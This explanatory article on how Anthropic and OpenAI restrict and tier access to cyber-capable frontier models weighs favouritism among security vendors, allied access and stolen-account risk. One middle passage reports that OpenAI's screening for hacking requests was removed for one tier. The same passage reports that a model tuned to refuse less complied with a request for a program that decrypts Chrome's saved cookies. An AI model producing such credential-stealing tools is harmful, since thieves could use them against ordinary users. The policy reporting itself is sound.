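Ordinary European companies may have gotten access to Mythos 5 before ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The August announcement set no nationality condition for Claude Security, so a German manufacturer with an Enterprise plan could apparently scan its code with the model almost three weeks before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access. The October rules for Defense Access and Red Team Access don't require applicants to be American either. But if a European power company needs Specialized Access to have its grid tested, a foreign government would help decide whether its testers qualify.

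Some allies have concluded that they can't count on American models. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes how the June restrictions led them to discuss a future without guaranteed access, and cites reports that the restrictions encouraged AI development elsewhere, especially in Asia. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht had already cited the restricted release of Mythos in arguing that countries were wrong to plan on getting by with good-enough models, because access to frontier models would soon be limited for economic and security reasons. His case grew stronger in June, when even countries that had been promised the model lost it overnight.

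### Are AI companies picking winners?

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that a security firm's success used to depend mostly on its people, data and infrastructure, but now also depends on whether an AI company gives it access to its models. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Limiting access also suited the AI companies, which could sell their strongest models while keeping them away from criminals.

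This complaint combines two problems that need different solutions. A small hospital supplier wants its code checked and doesn't care who else has the model, but a security vendor may lose customers to a competitor whose product runs on Mythos. The security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from the first day, while a start-up with a similar product had to wait.

The supplier is among the defenders outside Glasswing who, HaystackID wrote, "inherit the threat model without the tool". They know that attackers will soon have such models but can't use one to prepare. Bloomberg Law's July 2026 report *Anthropic Model Fight Spurs Industry to Hedge AI Defensive Bets* found that security leaders without access were experimenting with AI agents, open-source models and more expensive frontier models. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*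 warns that restricted releases could leave power over AI in a few hands.

Anthropic said in August that it had always meant to reach as many defenders as it safely could, and that it would widen access as its safeguards improved. Its record mostly supports this, since direct access was first limited to about 50 chosen organisations and now anyone with a paid plan can apply for it.

The August expansion worked well for the hospital supplier. The supplier no longer had to persuade Anthropic that an attack on its code would affect 100 million people. It only had to buy an Enterprise plan, though the price is still a barrier.

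The security vendor got much less. Anthropic invited interested firms to register and said it was already working with its partners, so existing partners kept their lead. The August plan may have given Anthropic more control over access, since it would decide which products could include Mythos and which groups received the credits. Anthropic also sells its own scanner, so some vendors now need permission from a competitor.

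Anthropic currently decides who gets access, with the US government helping to decide on the highest level. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might be best suited to run large security projects like Glasswing in the long term. If such a body also decided on access, or at least heard appeals, vendors would have less reason to suspect favouritism.

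### How OpenAI chose its defenders

OpenAI was less selective than Anthropic at first. In April, it released GPT-5.4-Cyber through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which was open to thousands of vetted defenders when Mythos was open to about 50 organisations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Wider access was less risky for OpenAI because its model was worse than Mythos at finding vulnerabilities.

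OpenAI checks whether applicants are who they claim to be and have a legitimate reason to use the model. Anthropic selected organisations for Glasswing based on how much harm an attack on them could do. An honest developer of a small appointment-booking program could pass OpenAI's checks but would not have qualified for Glasswing. Identity checks also work for thousands of people, whereas a company that picks partners by hand can look at each one closely and has fewer accounts to watch.

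On 10 August, eleven days before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded its defender programme, Daybreak, and divided it into two tiers. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders. Daybreak Blue gives them GPT-5.6 Sol without the system that screens requests about hacking, for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained to do more attack research and refuse fewer requests for it.

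OpenAI tested the models on requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. The ordinary version of Sol completed 1.5% of them, Sol with Blue access 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Switching off the screening made almost no difference because Sol itself still refused the requests. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with a prompt for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. Such a program would be as useful to a thief as to a tester.

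Anthropic can give every tier the same Mythos model because it mostly adjusts the classifiers around it. OpenAI needed another model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for its upper tier, and the extra training mainly made it more willing to help. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored slightly lower than Sol on one of OpenAI's own tests of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to its sometimes shorter and less detailed reports.

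| | OpenAI's Daybreak, 10 August | Direct access to Mythos, 21 August | Anthropic's CVP, from 6 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could get in | Individuals and organisations, in both tiers | Organisations selected for Glasswing | Individuals in the lowest tier, organisations in all three |
| Main test | Identity and authorised work | Importance of the organisation and strict security controls | Identity, then evidence of skill and security for higher tiers |
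| Protection against stolen logins | Hardware keys for all individual accounts from 1 September | Controls that Anthropic didn't list | Phishing-resistant login in the higher tiers, and in all tiers from 15 December |
| Use in products for customers | Allowed for companies such as IBM and CrowdStrike | In development | Separate approval for each service or product |

By October, Anthropic had adopted much of OpenAI's approach. Both companies let people apply, verified who they were and reserved attack work for a higher tier. OpenAI still offered more to independent bug hunters because it accepted individuals into Daybreak Red, while Anthropic limited Red Team Access to organisations.

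The US government also influenced OpenAI's releases. In June it asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and the company began with a preview for partners the government had approved. OpenAI's August post on Daybreak describes identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations, but no joint review with officials like the one for Specialized Access.

OpenAI's scheme has the kingmaker problem too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) names five companies that could build the models into their products and services. Three of them, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, had been launch partners in Glasswing. Large security firms are useful partners because they have many customers, but that also means the firms with the most customers tend to get the best models first.

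### Is access growing too slowly or too fast?

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, criticised the White House's interventions, warning that the US would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). OpenAI argues on security grounds that trusted defenders everywhere should get access first, because they have little time before attackers use AI at scale. On this view, waiting leaves flaws unfound and pushes defenders towards open models.

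Others worry about each new user. The White House raised security concerns about adding 70 organisations. HaystackID reported that the technology analyst Carmi Levy had reservations about expanding to hundreds, although more partners would also mean more people working on defence. OpenAI admits that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and from the models' own behaviour. It delayed its next model, Astra, days before the Daybreak expansion because testing showed critical hacking abilities.

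Giving more organisations access makes a stolen account more likely, but the risk may already be high with 200 users. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance per year that a criminal gets into its account, independently of the others. The chance of at least one break-in per year is then about 39% with 50 organisations, 87% with 200, and almost 100% with 1,000. Anthropic would therefore have to plan for stolen accounts even if it had stopped expanding in June. Adding users would still lead to more break-ins, and the harm would depend on what each thief can do before Anthropic notices.

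This favours wide access to limited tools and narrow access to the rest, an approach both companies had more or less adopted by October. Someone who breaks into a Claude Security account gets descriptions of flaws in one company's code, whereas a Red Team account gives them a model that writes exploits on request. The fear of moving too fast therefore makes most sense for Red Team access.

Stolen accounts also become less valuable as open-weight models improve, since a criminal who can download an equally good model has little reason to steal a login. An organisation that was too risky for Mythos 5 in June might therefore be a reasonable choice by December. But by then it would be asking for Mythos 5.2, and there would be the same argument about who can have that model.
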